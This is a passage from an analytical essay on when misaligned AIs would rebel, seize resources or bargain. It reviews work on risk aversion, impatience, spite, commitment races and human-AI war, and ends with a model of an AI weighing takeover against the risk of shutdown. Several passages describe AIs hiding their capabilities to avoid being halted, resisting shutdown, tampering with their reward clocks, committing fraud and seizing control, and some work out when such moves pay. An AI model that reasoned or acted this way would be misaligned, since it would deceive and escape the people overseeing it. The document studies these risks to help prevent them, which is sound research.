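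Suppose an AI values making more copies of something, but only up to a limit. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the limit, the AI prefers a certain trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If the limit is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance. If the limit is far higher, the AI may stake everything on a tiny chance that strange physics, perhaps wormholes, would give it access to vastly more resources. A probability of 10^-20 of making 10^200 copies outweighs anything it could do by ordinary means. But it would have to do experiments to find out whether such physics exists, and doubling its share of the universe wouldn't double its chance of a discovery. So this AI may also be fairly risk-averse about its share.

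The last case is the least convincing. It requires an AI to base its decisions on extremely remote possibilities, and even then the AI might want control of the world to stop anyone from interrupting its experiments. The exceptions may also be more common than they sound. An AI that wants as many copies as possible and ignores exotic physics values resources roughly in proportion to their amount, and that goal is not especially strange.

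Salamon also appeals to human preferences. According to the legal scholar Richard Posner, most people would choose the certainty of a happy life over a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years. Salamon would take the gamble, but expects most of us would refuse it at a low enough probability, such as one in 10^20. This is decent evidence that humans don't value extra life in proportion to its length, but weaker evidence about AIs, except perhaps those that learn their preferences from us.

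*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that the goals AIs acquire by accident may well take few resources to satisfy. The most notable candidate is a desire for the reward that developers use in training. Giving an AI a high score takes almost no resources, but an AI that wanted high scores guaranteed for ever might need to control whoever awards them, which would take substantial resources.

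A calculation in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) illustrates how little a risk-averse AI might accept in exchange for cooperating. The AI's utility from having w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly and then flattens out just below 1. It believes that it has a 50% chance of gaining the universe if it rebels, and that humans are 51% likely to pay what they promised if it cooperates. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would want more than half the universe, even if payment were certain.

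If we replace 0.01 in that formula with 0.000001, the price of cooperation rises to about $3.94 million. This second AI is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it seems to care very little about risk in small gambles. But it would prefer a slightly better chance of a few million dollars to an even chance of the universe. Tests with small stakes could therefore make an AI look much more reckless than it would be when the stakes are large.

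These results depend heavily on the AI's trust in the peaceful option. In the regional example, the AI is sure of keeping its 0.2 share. If it thought it had only a 40% chance of keeping that share and would otherwise get nothing, the satiable AI's p\* would fall from 1 to 0.4. An AI with modest wants might then fight just to secure its share. Salamon makes a similar point about promises of payment, which humans might break or be too disorganised to keep. Small promises that humans can keep quickly are easier to trust. Salamon also notes that a deal can't deter an AI powerful enough to be more confident of winning than of being paid.

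Risk aversion can even encourage some kinds of exploitation, so extremely cautious AIs could forgo world conquest and still commit a lot of petty fraud. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The AI that would accept $394 not to rebel would cooperate here too, but a much more risk-averse AI would steal the $10.

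### Delay, survival and moral limits

A seizure that takes years is less attractive to an impatient agent. Suppose the AI benefits from its holding every year, but values each year 90% as much as the year before. If it values every unit equally and gets nothing during the struggle, a five-year struggle raises its p\* from 0.22 to 0.38, and a ten-year struggle raises it to 0.64. If the struggle would take fifteen years, even certain victory wouldn't make the seizure worthwhile.

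Salamon imagines an extreme version, an AI so focused on the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, because escaping would take several seconds. But such an AI might be hard to build. It could tamper with the clock that measures its seconds, and if it had a more robust idea of time, it might try to invent a time machine.

Impatience can also make exploitation more attractive, because later punishment does little to deter an AI that hardly cares about the future. Suppose the AI could take 0.9 now and keep it for a year, but would then certainly lose everything for good. If it valued each year 90% as much as the year before, it would refuse, because keeping 0.2 indefinitely would be worth more than twice as much to it. If it valued each year only 70% as much as the year before, it would take the 0.9.

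Caring about its own survival can make an AI more or less willing to attack, depending on whether attacking or keeping the peace puts it in more danger. Suppose the AI that values every unit equally also dislikes being shut down, and counts it as a loss of 0.5. If a failed attack would lead to shutdown, p\* rises from 0.22 to 0.50. Now suppose instead that the AI would lose only its capacity if it failed, but would have a 20% chance of being replaced with a newer model if it kept the peace. In that case, the dislike of shutdown lowers p\* from 0.18 to 0.07.

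*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it was to run for any particular length of time. It would therefore have no reason to seize anything merely to avoid shutdown. But the threat of shutdown presumably wouldn't deter it from stealing either, so something else would have to restrain it.

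An AI system can also run as many copies, and each copy might care about the others as much as about itself. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that paying one copy could then be enough to satisfy them all. The same attitude could also make a copy more willing to sacrifice itself. Suppose ten copies share the 0.2 equally, and one considers an attack that would lose only its own 0.02 if it failed. If that copy cares equally about all ten, it would still have 0.18 of what it values after a defeat, and its p\* is only about 0.03.

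Some agents care about results but also object to the means of exploitation. Thorstad's refusal to rob banks is an ordinary example. If the AI that values every unit equally subtracted 0.3 from the value of attacking, whether or not the attack succeeded, its p\* would rise to 0.56. If it subtracted more than 0.7, no chance of success would be high enough. An absolute prohibition has the same effect without assigning a number to the wrong. But an AI with a strict rule against violence and none against bluffing might cheat everyone without ever fighting. Moral feelings can also favour conflict, since an agent may think it has a duty to punish.

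### Preferences that favour conflict

The essays by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk treat conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite and a taste for risk, as a separate cause of conflict. Two AIs might be able to prove their strength to each other and bind themselves to keep a treaty. That would remove some common reasons for fighting, but they might still fight if they didn't want the treaty.

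Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It might target everyone, only members of a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. An AI of the last kind, a vengeful one, could be peaceful until someone broke a promise to it. Macé and colleagues distinguish vengefulness from punishing others as a deterrent, which an agent might do without wanting to hurt them. They also list excessive concern for honour or status as a preference that could lead to conflict.

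A calculation supports Clifton's view that an AI would probably see some loss in fighting. Suppose the AI and its rival are equally likely to win a fight that destroys a tenth of the resource. If both value every unit equally, each expects to get 45% of the original resource by fighting. Both would prefer any split that gives the AI between 45% and 55% to fighting.

Now suppose that each values an outcome as its own holding minus half of the other's. Fighting is worth 0.225 to each, and each needs a share of at least 0.483 to do as well from a peaceful split. The AI's share must now be between 0.483 and 0.517, a third of the earlier range. The range disappears only when both dislike each other's gains as much as they value their own. If the rival isn't spiteful at all, there is always some split that both prefer to fighting, however spiteful the AI becomes, though the range may be tiny.

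If both AIs like risk, there may be no way to split the resource that both prefer to fighting. With the squared utility from the table, each would need 0.64 of the resource to do as well as it expects to do by fighting. But they could toss a coin for the whole resource. That would give them the gamble they enjoy without destroying a tenth of the resource, so both would expect to do better than by fighting, provided that the loser would hand over its share.

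A fight therefore makes neither side worse off only if their interests are almost completely opposed. Milder spite leaves some deals that both sides would accept, but when the range of such deals is only about 0.03 wide, one side could miss it by slightly misjudging the other's strength or demands.

### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training might make an AI spiteful. The most direct is to select agents by performance relative to others. Suppose two agents are each about to score 10 points in a contest, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. Sabotage lowers that agent's reward if training rewards points, but if developers keep only the higher scorer, the saboteur wins by 9 points to 7. An agent that simply wants its rivals to do badly would reliably find such opportunities, so repeated selection could favour that desire.

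An agent could also learn sabotage as a tactic without wanting anyone to suffer. Unlike a spiteful agent, it would have no reason to continue after the contest was over. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so they are more likely to last than other features of an agent's behaviour. Their argument about relative performance is theoretical, and how much it matters depends on how often developers train AIs this way.

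Spite can also be profitable because of how others respond to it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) studies games in which one agent's activity affects the other's earnings. In one game, two agents each choose a level of activity and earn that level multiplied by the difference between 30 and their combined level. Two selfish agents would each choose 10 and earn 100.

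Suppose one of them becomes spiteful and counts a third of the other's earnings as a loss to itself, and the selfish agent knows this. The spiteful agent raises its activity to 12, and the selfish agent's best response is to cut back to 9. The spiteful agent now earns 108 and the selfish one earns 81. If the selfish agent becomes equally spiteful, its earnings rise to about 84, but the first agent's fall to about 84 too. Both then earn less than when both were selfish.

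Alex Possajennikov had earlier found how much spite or altruism is stable in games like this. An attitude is stable if a few agents with a different one couldn't spread through the population. A stable agent gives the other's earnings a weight of κ/(2 − κ), where κ measures how much one agent's activity helps or harms the other. In the example, κ is −1, so the weight is −1/3. When activity helps the other agent, κ is positive and evolution favours altruism.

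This result assumes that agents always adapt to each other's preferences. A spiteful agent would gain nothing from its reputation against a stubborn agent that chose 10 every time. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when such stubborn agents are possible, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out the best response also carries even a slightly larger penalty than repeating a fixed action, the stubborn agents win, and in a single game spite doesn't last.

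But agents that face many different games would need to learn many fixed actions, and learning each one takes resources. When it takes enough, agents do better by applying a single preference everywhere, and spite or altruism can be stable again. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two such games. When one game was strongly harmful and the other mildly helpful, spite evolved even if only about a tenth of play was in the harmful game. When the harm and the help were equally strong and equally common, the agents became somewhat altruistic.

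We can't infer from the simulations how often spite would evolve in practice, because DiGiovanni and colleagues deliberately set the penalty for extra actions high enough for general preferences to win, and assumed that agents know one another's preferences. They suggest that AIs trained together by reinforcement learning might develop similar preferences, because rewards strengthen successful behaviour much as fitness differences spread successful traits through a population. Training also often favours simple solutions. But the comparison holds only to the extent that the training tasks resemble the model.

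An AI could also copy spite from people. If it learns by imitating humans who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, a desire for revenge would help it predict what they do. Macé and colleagues add that training may fail to correct excessive punishments. Suppose a group of AIs learns to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as no AI betrays another, the punishment is never carried out, so training can't reveal that it is too harsh. The problem would appear only after training, perhaps when a misunderstanding triggers the punishment.

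### Whether AIs would maximise expected utility

All these calculations assume that the AI maximises expected utility. A common argument for this assumption, which grew out of work by Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky, is that others could take advantage of an agent that didn't. Suppose someone with an apple prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. They would pay a penny for each swap and end up with an apple again, three pennies poorer. A capable AI would presumably avoid such trades, so according to this argument it would act as if it were maximising expected utility.

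The conclusion relies on four conditions on an agent's preferences. The argument that an agent violating a condition can be led into a certain loss supports only three of them. It doesn't support the fourth, continuity, which the break-even probability depends on. If an agent prefers victory to peace and peace to defeat, continuity requires that it would give up peace for a gamble between victory and defeat at some chance of victory short of certainty. An AI that refused to risk defeat at any odds would violate this condition. It might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million or even a one-in-a-billion risk of defeat, but nobody could use this to lead it into a certain loss. It would have no break-even probability below 1, even if it wanted victory very much. An AI would also violate continuity if it would give up peace for any chance of victory, however small.

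AIs may not satisfy the other three conditions either. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as the fruit example, yet companies succeed despite this. A circular preference is harmless unless somebody notices it and has something suitable to trade. People who exploit others usually use fraud, threats or economic power, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against those. Calculating expected utility exactly is also too slow for most realistic problems. Competition may well push AIs towards consistency, especially in situations they often face, but we should expect only approximate consistency.

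An AI that only approximates expected utility might be cautious in familiar situations and reckless in strange ones, so its p\* in one test might not predict what it would do elsewhere. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that real preferences would be messy, but argues that deals could still work if an AI generally preferred a likely modest payment to a less likely takeover.

Even if an AI were perfectly consistent, we could infer very little from that alone, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of utilities. An AI could do so by always attacking or by never attacking, depending on whether it values attack or restraint. All five AIs in the table maximise expected utility, yet their break-even probabilities range from 0.05 to 1. To predict which of them a real AI would resemble, we need evidence about how its developers trained it and how it behaves.

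## Why agents that prefer a deal may still fight

An agent would rather attack than keep what it has under peace if its chance of winning is above its break-even probability. But a rival can often prevent the attack by offering more, so to predict conflict we also need to know why the rival wouldn't make that offer or why the agent wouldn't accept it.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are disputing a resource of size 1, and each values every unit equally. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a share d of the resource. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A, so A prefers any larger share to a war. It is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, so B would rather let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) than fight. The bargaining range is everything between these limits:

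p(1 − d) < A's share < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If the odds are even and a war would destroy a fifth of the resource, A wants more than 0.4 and B will let it have up to 0.6. The width of this range equals d, the share that a war would destroy, whatever the odds. If A has a 70% chance of winning, as in the data centre example, the range shifts to 0.56–0.76 but doesn't shrink. A's strength affects how much it gets, but doesn't by itself remove the deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

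This is a version of Fearon's argument about states. It assumes that there is some true probability of A winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the resource can be divided. Even if it can't, as when two AIs each want sole control of the same machine, they could take turns, pay each other or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. Powell also finds that when the thing in dispute is indivisible, there are still deals that both sides prefer to fighting. But as Clifton points out, the loser of a lottery has no reason to concede unless it is somehow bound to honour the result.

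Rational agents who fight have usually missed a deal both would have preferred. Clifton's essay, which builds on Fearon's article, gives three main reasons this could happen. The agents may have private information they don't want to disclose, be unable to bind themselves to a peaceful settlement, or bind themselves to incompatible demands.

### Asking for too much

Suppose A and B agree about p, but A doesn't know how costly B would find a war. Let c be the cost of a war to A and b its cost to B, each as a fraction of what the whole resource is worth to that agent. War is then worth p − c to A and 1 − p − b to B. A thinks b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

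Let k be the amount by which A's demand exceeds p. Accepting would leave B with 1 − p − k, so B fights if b is less than k. A gives this a probability of k/C. A's expected utility is therefore

(1 − k/C)(p + k) + (k/C)(p − c) = p + k − k(k + c)/C

A larger demand gets A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. As k rises, A's expected payoff changes at a rate of 1 − (2k + c)/C, which is zero when k = (C − c)/2. A does best with that k, and the probability of war is then (C − c)/2C. If c is at least as large as C, A does best to demand only p, and there is no war.

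The table shows what happens with even odds and C = 0.4.

| A's cost of war (c) | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0% |

When c is 0.1, A could demand 0.5 and be certain to get it. Demanding 0.65 is worth about 0.556 on average, so A takes a 37.5% risk of war for an expected gain of less than 0.06. Suppose B's cost is 0.05, and they fight. Any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.55 would have been better for both than war. A demanded more because it didn't know B's cost, and B was more likely than not to accept 0.65.

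Fearon proves that, for a broad class of beliefs about B's cost of fighting, A runs some risk of war whenever its own cost is small enough. Letting A make only one offer is a simplification, but Fearon reports similar results for more complex bargaining.

A's values affect the chance of war through c, the harm A expects from a war divided by the value A places on the whole resource. Suppose A counts the harm as a loss of 10. If A values the resource at 100, c is 0.1. If A values it at only 33, c is about 0.3, and the chance of war falls to 12.5%. An AI that doesn't care about anything the war would ruin has a c close to zero and would accept a 50% chance of war. Spite could make c negative, because A would count B's losses as gains. At c = −0.1, the chance of war would be 62.5%, and no division would satisfy both sides if B's cost were below 0.1.

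A's uncertainty about B's values also affects whether they fight. In the table, B's cost could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, with an average of 0.2. If A knew that it was between 0.1 and 0.3, the average would be the same, but an A with a cost of 0.1 would now demand 0.6. Every possible B would accept that, so there would be no war. An AI that had dealt with many others like B would probably have a narrower range of guesses than one that had never met anything like it. Unfamiliar values could therefore cause conflict even if they were no more aggressive than familiar ones.

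A learns nothing if B just tells it how much B would lose in a war. Whatever B's true losses would be, it gets a better offer if A believes they would be near zero, so even a B that dreads war has a reason to say that it doesn't. Fearon proves that if A doesn't choose its demand at random, statements that B loses nothing by making change neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

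B can be more convincing if it does something that a less determined B would avoid, such as mobilising an army. But the actions that best show a willingness to fight often make fighting more likely. B might also fight A to deter others. If ten neighbours would each take 5 units from B once it was known to give in, B might rather lose 20 units fighting A than 50 units to them.

A and B may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is p and B thinks its own is r. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resource, no division satisfies both when p + r is more than 1.25. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, both would still accept a division that gives A between 48% and 52%, but at 65% each, no division would satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds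 at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but telling the Russians how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Being smarter doesn't remove the incentive to bluff. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that general advances in AI may not solve such bargaining problems by default.

### Deals that nobody can guarantee

Two agents with no secrets from each other may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. With no sheriff to punish a murder, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. In ordinary business, people who cheat risk losing future deals with their victims, but a gunslinger who shoots first doesn't face that risk because his victim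 is dead.

AIs that could lock each other out of a data centre in a fraction of a second might be in a similar position. Suppose that they are competing for something worth 1 to each of them, that whichever strikes first wins 65% of the time, and that each loses 0.1 by fighting. Striking first is then worth 0.55 to either AI. Both would prefer an equal split to a war in which they attacked at the same time, but no split can give both of them more than 0.55. Fearon doubts that advantages this large are common among states. The European powers, for example, had been at peace with the same weapons for years before July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

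Changes in power can cause the same difficulty more slowly. Suppose the resource yields 1 unit this year and 1 next year. The winner of a war this year would get both years' yields, but the war would destroy a fifth of each. B has a 70% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to B. By next year A will be stronger, and B would have only a 10% chance of winning. Fighting then would be worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to B, so A could keep the peace by leaving B just that much. Even if A gave B everything this year, B could expect only 1.08 in total, so B attacks now.

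Both would do better with a deal that gave B 0.6 each year. B would get 1.2 in total, and A would get 0.8 rather than the 0.48 it can expect from the war. But A can't credibly promise to hand over 0.6 next year, when B will have no way to enforce the deal. As Fearon notes, B attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects A to attack it later.

If A's chance of winning next year were only 60%, B could still get 0.32 then, and A could keep the peace by giving B a little over 0.8 this year. Powell accordingly finds that bargaining can break down when shifts in power are large and rapid. Patience also matters. If B cared half as much about next year as about this year, A could offer it enough now to prevent an attack even with the larger shift.

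Sometimes the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon thinks this can cause war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes the odds of winning a war. Two AIs could transfer computing capacity one machine at a time and adjust the terms as they went, but they couldn't easily divide a password that gives control of everything.

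*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies the reasoning about power shifts to humans who can halt the development of a more capable AI. In this model, humans halt development if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now. This can be a loss for both sides that a binding promise from the AI would have avoided, but the AI might later find a way around whatever enforces the promise. Mohseni also shows that the problem can be solved if the AI cares enough about humans to treat them well once it no longer has to.

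Humans would still need to know how much the AI cared, and whether it would keep caring. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar problem the United States would face if it gained overwhelming power through AI and wanted to reassure other countries. A sacrifice that looks large today might be trivial compared with what the country could later take. Other governments might also believe its intentions were good but doubt that it would keep to them when tempted. An AI's values could change too, for instance if its developers retrained it.

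### Commitments that collide

Agents who can make unbreakable promises may still fight, because they can also make unbreakable demands. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource, and each can either commit to accepting no less than 0.7 of it or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split it equally. If only one commits, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both commit, they fight and end up with 0.2 each.

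A expects to do better by binding itself if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will stay flexible. If A and B each put the other's chance of staying flexible at a half, each expects 0.45 from binding itself and 0.4 from staying flexible, so both bind themselves. They then fight even though neither misjudged the other's strength or how much it minded a war, because each had to guess what the other would commit to.

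If A can see that B has already bound itself to demand 0.7, A does better to take 0.3 than to fight and get 0.2. So each has a reason to commit first, perhaps before thinking carefully about what to demand. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that consequentialists, meaning agents that choose actions for their results, can bring about disaster by committing too soon. An agent might even avoid finding out what its rival has done, since it can't be pressured by a commitment it doesn't know about. If both do this, neither finds out in time that their demands are incompatible.

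The demands don't have to be greedy. One AI might commit to an equal division of the machines because it thinks that is fair, and another to a division based on how much useful work each AI does. They could then fight even though each would have accepted a deal it considered fair.

It is hard to say how often advanced AIs would get caught in such a race. An AI that can see the danger might also be clever enough to wait. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could resist the pressure simply by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

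Another proposal, *Boomerang*, adds a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others decide. In the example, A and B could discover that they had both demanded 0.7. This works only if they adopt the procedure before binding themselves in some other way, and an agent that expects to commit first may not want to adopt it.

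### What AIs could do that states can't

AIs might be much better than governments at proving what they intend. An AI could let another AI inspect a copy of it, whereas a government can't let rivals read its leaders' minds. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how such inspection could help in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program. If both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays everything else, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching programs.

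*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. In its main example, one country doesn't know whether the other's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could then attack. So a strong country may refuse inspection and end up in a war that both sides would have avoided if its strength had been known. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the players programs that disclose their secrets only if the other player's program is committed to a particular agreement, which can include not attacking the weak point. They prove that any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, can then be stable as long as it gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

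AIs could also solve the problem of broken promises by building a successor together. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staplers. They could design a third AI that wants both in agreed proportions and give it everything they control. Neither could later grow stronger and break the deal, because neither would have kept any power of its own. Researchers sometimes call this a value handshake.

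These are good reasons to think that very advanced AIs could avoid many of the wars that humans fight. But DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the abilities their model requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical, and that differently built agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Tennenholtz's program has an extreme form of this weakness, since it would betray a partner whose program did the same thing but was written differently. Later researchers have designed more tolerant programs.

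Clifton also worries that designing a more transparent successor could take months, and that an AI that spent them on this might fall behind a rival that spent them on weapons. Even much later, an AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that require a lot of computing power. The rival would also have to check that the copy it was inspecting was the one that would make the decisions.

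Partial progress could make things worse, because an AI that is slightly better at making its threats credible may make more of them, and some will fail. Conditional commitments can make a peaceful outcome stable, but they usually make many such outcomes stable, each with a different division of the gains, so A and B can still commit to different ones. They could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to try a second bargaining procedure if their first demands are incompatible, or by using safe Pareto improvements, which a later section explains.

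### Why humans and AIs might find it harder

Most of these solutions need both sides to inspect and bind themselves in ways that humans can't. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that conflict between humans and AGIs would be unusually hard to avoid if the AGIs had goals that conflict with ours and power roughly comparable to ours. (The next section covers AIs far stronger than humanity, which raise different questions.) Goldstein thinks three causes of war would be especially serious.

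Humans and AIs could easily misjudge their chances of winning a war. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory, and there has never been a war between AIs and humans to learn from. Such a war might be fought mostly over information and control of the internet, and biological weapons would not harm software. Humans also can't see how an AI would plan its attack, because its strategies come from training rather than written rules.

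Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein gives reasons to expect them to disagree. AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, and bluffing should work better when neither side knows much about the other. Humans may also be overconfident, because many think of AIs as tools that could never fight back. If humans put their chance of winning at 95% and the AIs put theirs at 40%, the two add up to 135%, and no deal would be acceptable to both, even if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake.

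This part of the argument seems fairly strong, and history somewhat supports the point about overconfidence. Rational leaders who met unexpected resistance in a negotiation should sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win a war than they had thought. Fearon didn't know of a clear case in which leaders reasoned this way. An AI might reason this way, but that wouldn't help much if the humans didn't.

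AIs may also have a reason to keep humans uncertain. In Mohseni's model, humans would halt an AI if they recognised that it was highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, including those that care about humans, because they too would rather continue than be halted. A test that reveals hidden capability therefore wouldn't show that the AI was hostile, though humans might well conclude that it was.

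Goldstein's second concern is that AIs will keep getting more powerful. Developers can predictably improve them with more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may help build better AIs. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because gradual change leaves time to renegotiate. Some likely disputes are also about power itself. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later negotiation, and letting AIs improve themselves would weaken humans in the same way. It is hard to find a compromise on either issue that doesn't change the balance of power.

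But a shift in power doesn't make war inevitable. A rising power that is content with existing arrangements, perhaps because it benefits from trade, has less reason to demand new ones. Humans could also respond to growing AI power by halting AI development rather than starting a war, although the AIs might resist that too.

The third concern is keeping a war limited once it has started. Enemies often do this by stopping at what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous limits such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

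Focal points make it easier for each side to be confident that the other will keep to a deal, and they usually depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. Countries spare each other's cities partly because each has cities of its own. AIs might have no cities, territory or civilians, and their data centres might be in the middle of human towns.

This explanation seems the weakest of the three. It mainly explains why a war would get worse, not why it would begin. Goldstein treats it as a commitment problem, but neither side in his example has a reason to break an agreement to hold back if it expects the other to keep it. Fearon considers a similar situation between states and thinks they could easily solve it by talking. AIs trained on human writing would already know about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons. They might have nothing comparable to offer in return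 for observing these limits, but the two sides could agree on an artificial exchange, such as sparing one data centre for each city spared.

### Differing values or differing power?

Suppose A and B both want as many digits of pi as possible and don't mind which of them does the calculating. They have no reason to fight over machines, though they might disagree about the best way to use them. Now suppose each cares only about the digits it calculates itself. Their values are still almost identical, but either could gain by taking the other's machines, and every problem in this section could arise between them. These conflicts therefore require some difference in what A and B want, but the difference can be very small.

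The causes of these fights depend on values to different degrees. First-strike advantages come mostly from technology and from the lack of anyone to enforce a deal. Rapid shifts in power come from how quickly AIs improve, although impatience and concern for the weaker side make them less dangerous. Bluffing depends more on values, since an agent's willingness to fight reflects how much it wants the prize and minds the damage. An honest AI might refuse to bluff, but that would help only if its rivals knew it was honest. Differing ideas of fairness can make incompatible commitments more likely, but two agents with the same idea of fairness could still both try to commit first.

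Goldstein's argument relies very little on AIs having strange values. He assumes that their goals conflict with ours, but he expects war mostly because of how AIs are built, how fast they improve and how little experience we have of fighting them. These reasons would apply almost as well to AIs that were selfish in an ordinary human way. Two AIs built alike might have fewer of these problems with each other than either would have with humans, even if one wanted paperclips and the other wanted staplers.

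Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI able to rewrite itself might change its values to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively, provided that others could partly observe the change. It might make itself value keeping its word, as Bostrom also imagined, or make itself enjoy revenge so that others would be afraid to refuse its demands. If someone refused anyway, it would then want to carry out the threat, even if doing so went against its original goals.

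## Models of a powerful AI choosing between taking and trading

A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to take what humans own at almost no risk to itself. The reasons why bargaining fails would then matter less, and it would be harder to explain why the AI should trade at all.

Several researchers have modelled this choice, and their conclusions range from near-certain confrontation to a fairly tolerable peace. Most of the difference comes from what they assume about how badly humans could hurt the AI, how much the AI cares about the future, and whether it needs anything humans make.

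### An AI that humans might shut down

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov considers an AI that earns a reward of 1 for each time step it keeps running. The AI values each step δ times as much as the one before, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. As long as humans control the AI, they shut it down with probability q at each step. The AI can instead seize control, which permanently removes this risk but causes it a one-time loss of C.

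If the AI cooperates, the chance that it is still running after *t* steps is (1 − q)^t, so its expected total is

1 + δ(1 − q) + δ²(1 − q)² + … = 1/(1 − δ(1 − q))

If it seizes control, it spends the first step doing so and then collects its reward forever, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C. Confrontation therefore pays when

C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − q))

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 steps of reward to the AI, and seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting what the AI loses in the conflict. The AI gains by confronting humans if it would lose less than 48.75 steps of reward in doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, that limit is only about 3.74 steps. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 wouldn't confront humans even if it would lose nothing in the conflict and the risk of shutdown were 50%.

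Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront humans unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. But in this model a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ended in shutdown, and the AI gave up one step of reward to make the attempt whether or not it succeeded, the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk would need about a 52% chance of success before confrontation was worthwhile.

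This AI also has no use for anything humans own. Its only reason to seize control is to avoid shutdown, so humans can make it less dangerous by being less likely to shut it down. If the risk of shutdown falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperating is worth about 91, and the AI would need a 93% chance of success to prefer a takeover. If humans would never shut it down, even a takeover that was certain to succeed and had no other downside would leave it slightly worse off, because it would waste a step. The model is useful for thinking about self-preservation, but much less so for thinking about an AI that wants other people's machines.

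In Saklakov's model, humans can also either trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would lose by confronting them, trust and cooperation can be stable. If it would lose nothing, humans who know this will shut it down. An AI that expects them to do so has even more reason to strike first.

### An AI that wants what humans make

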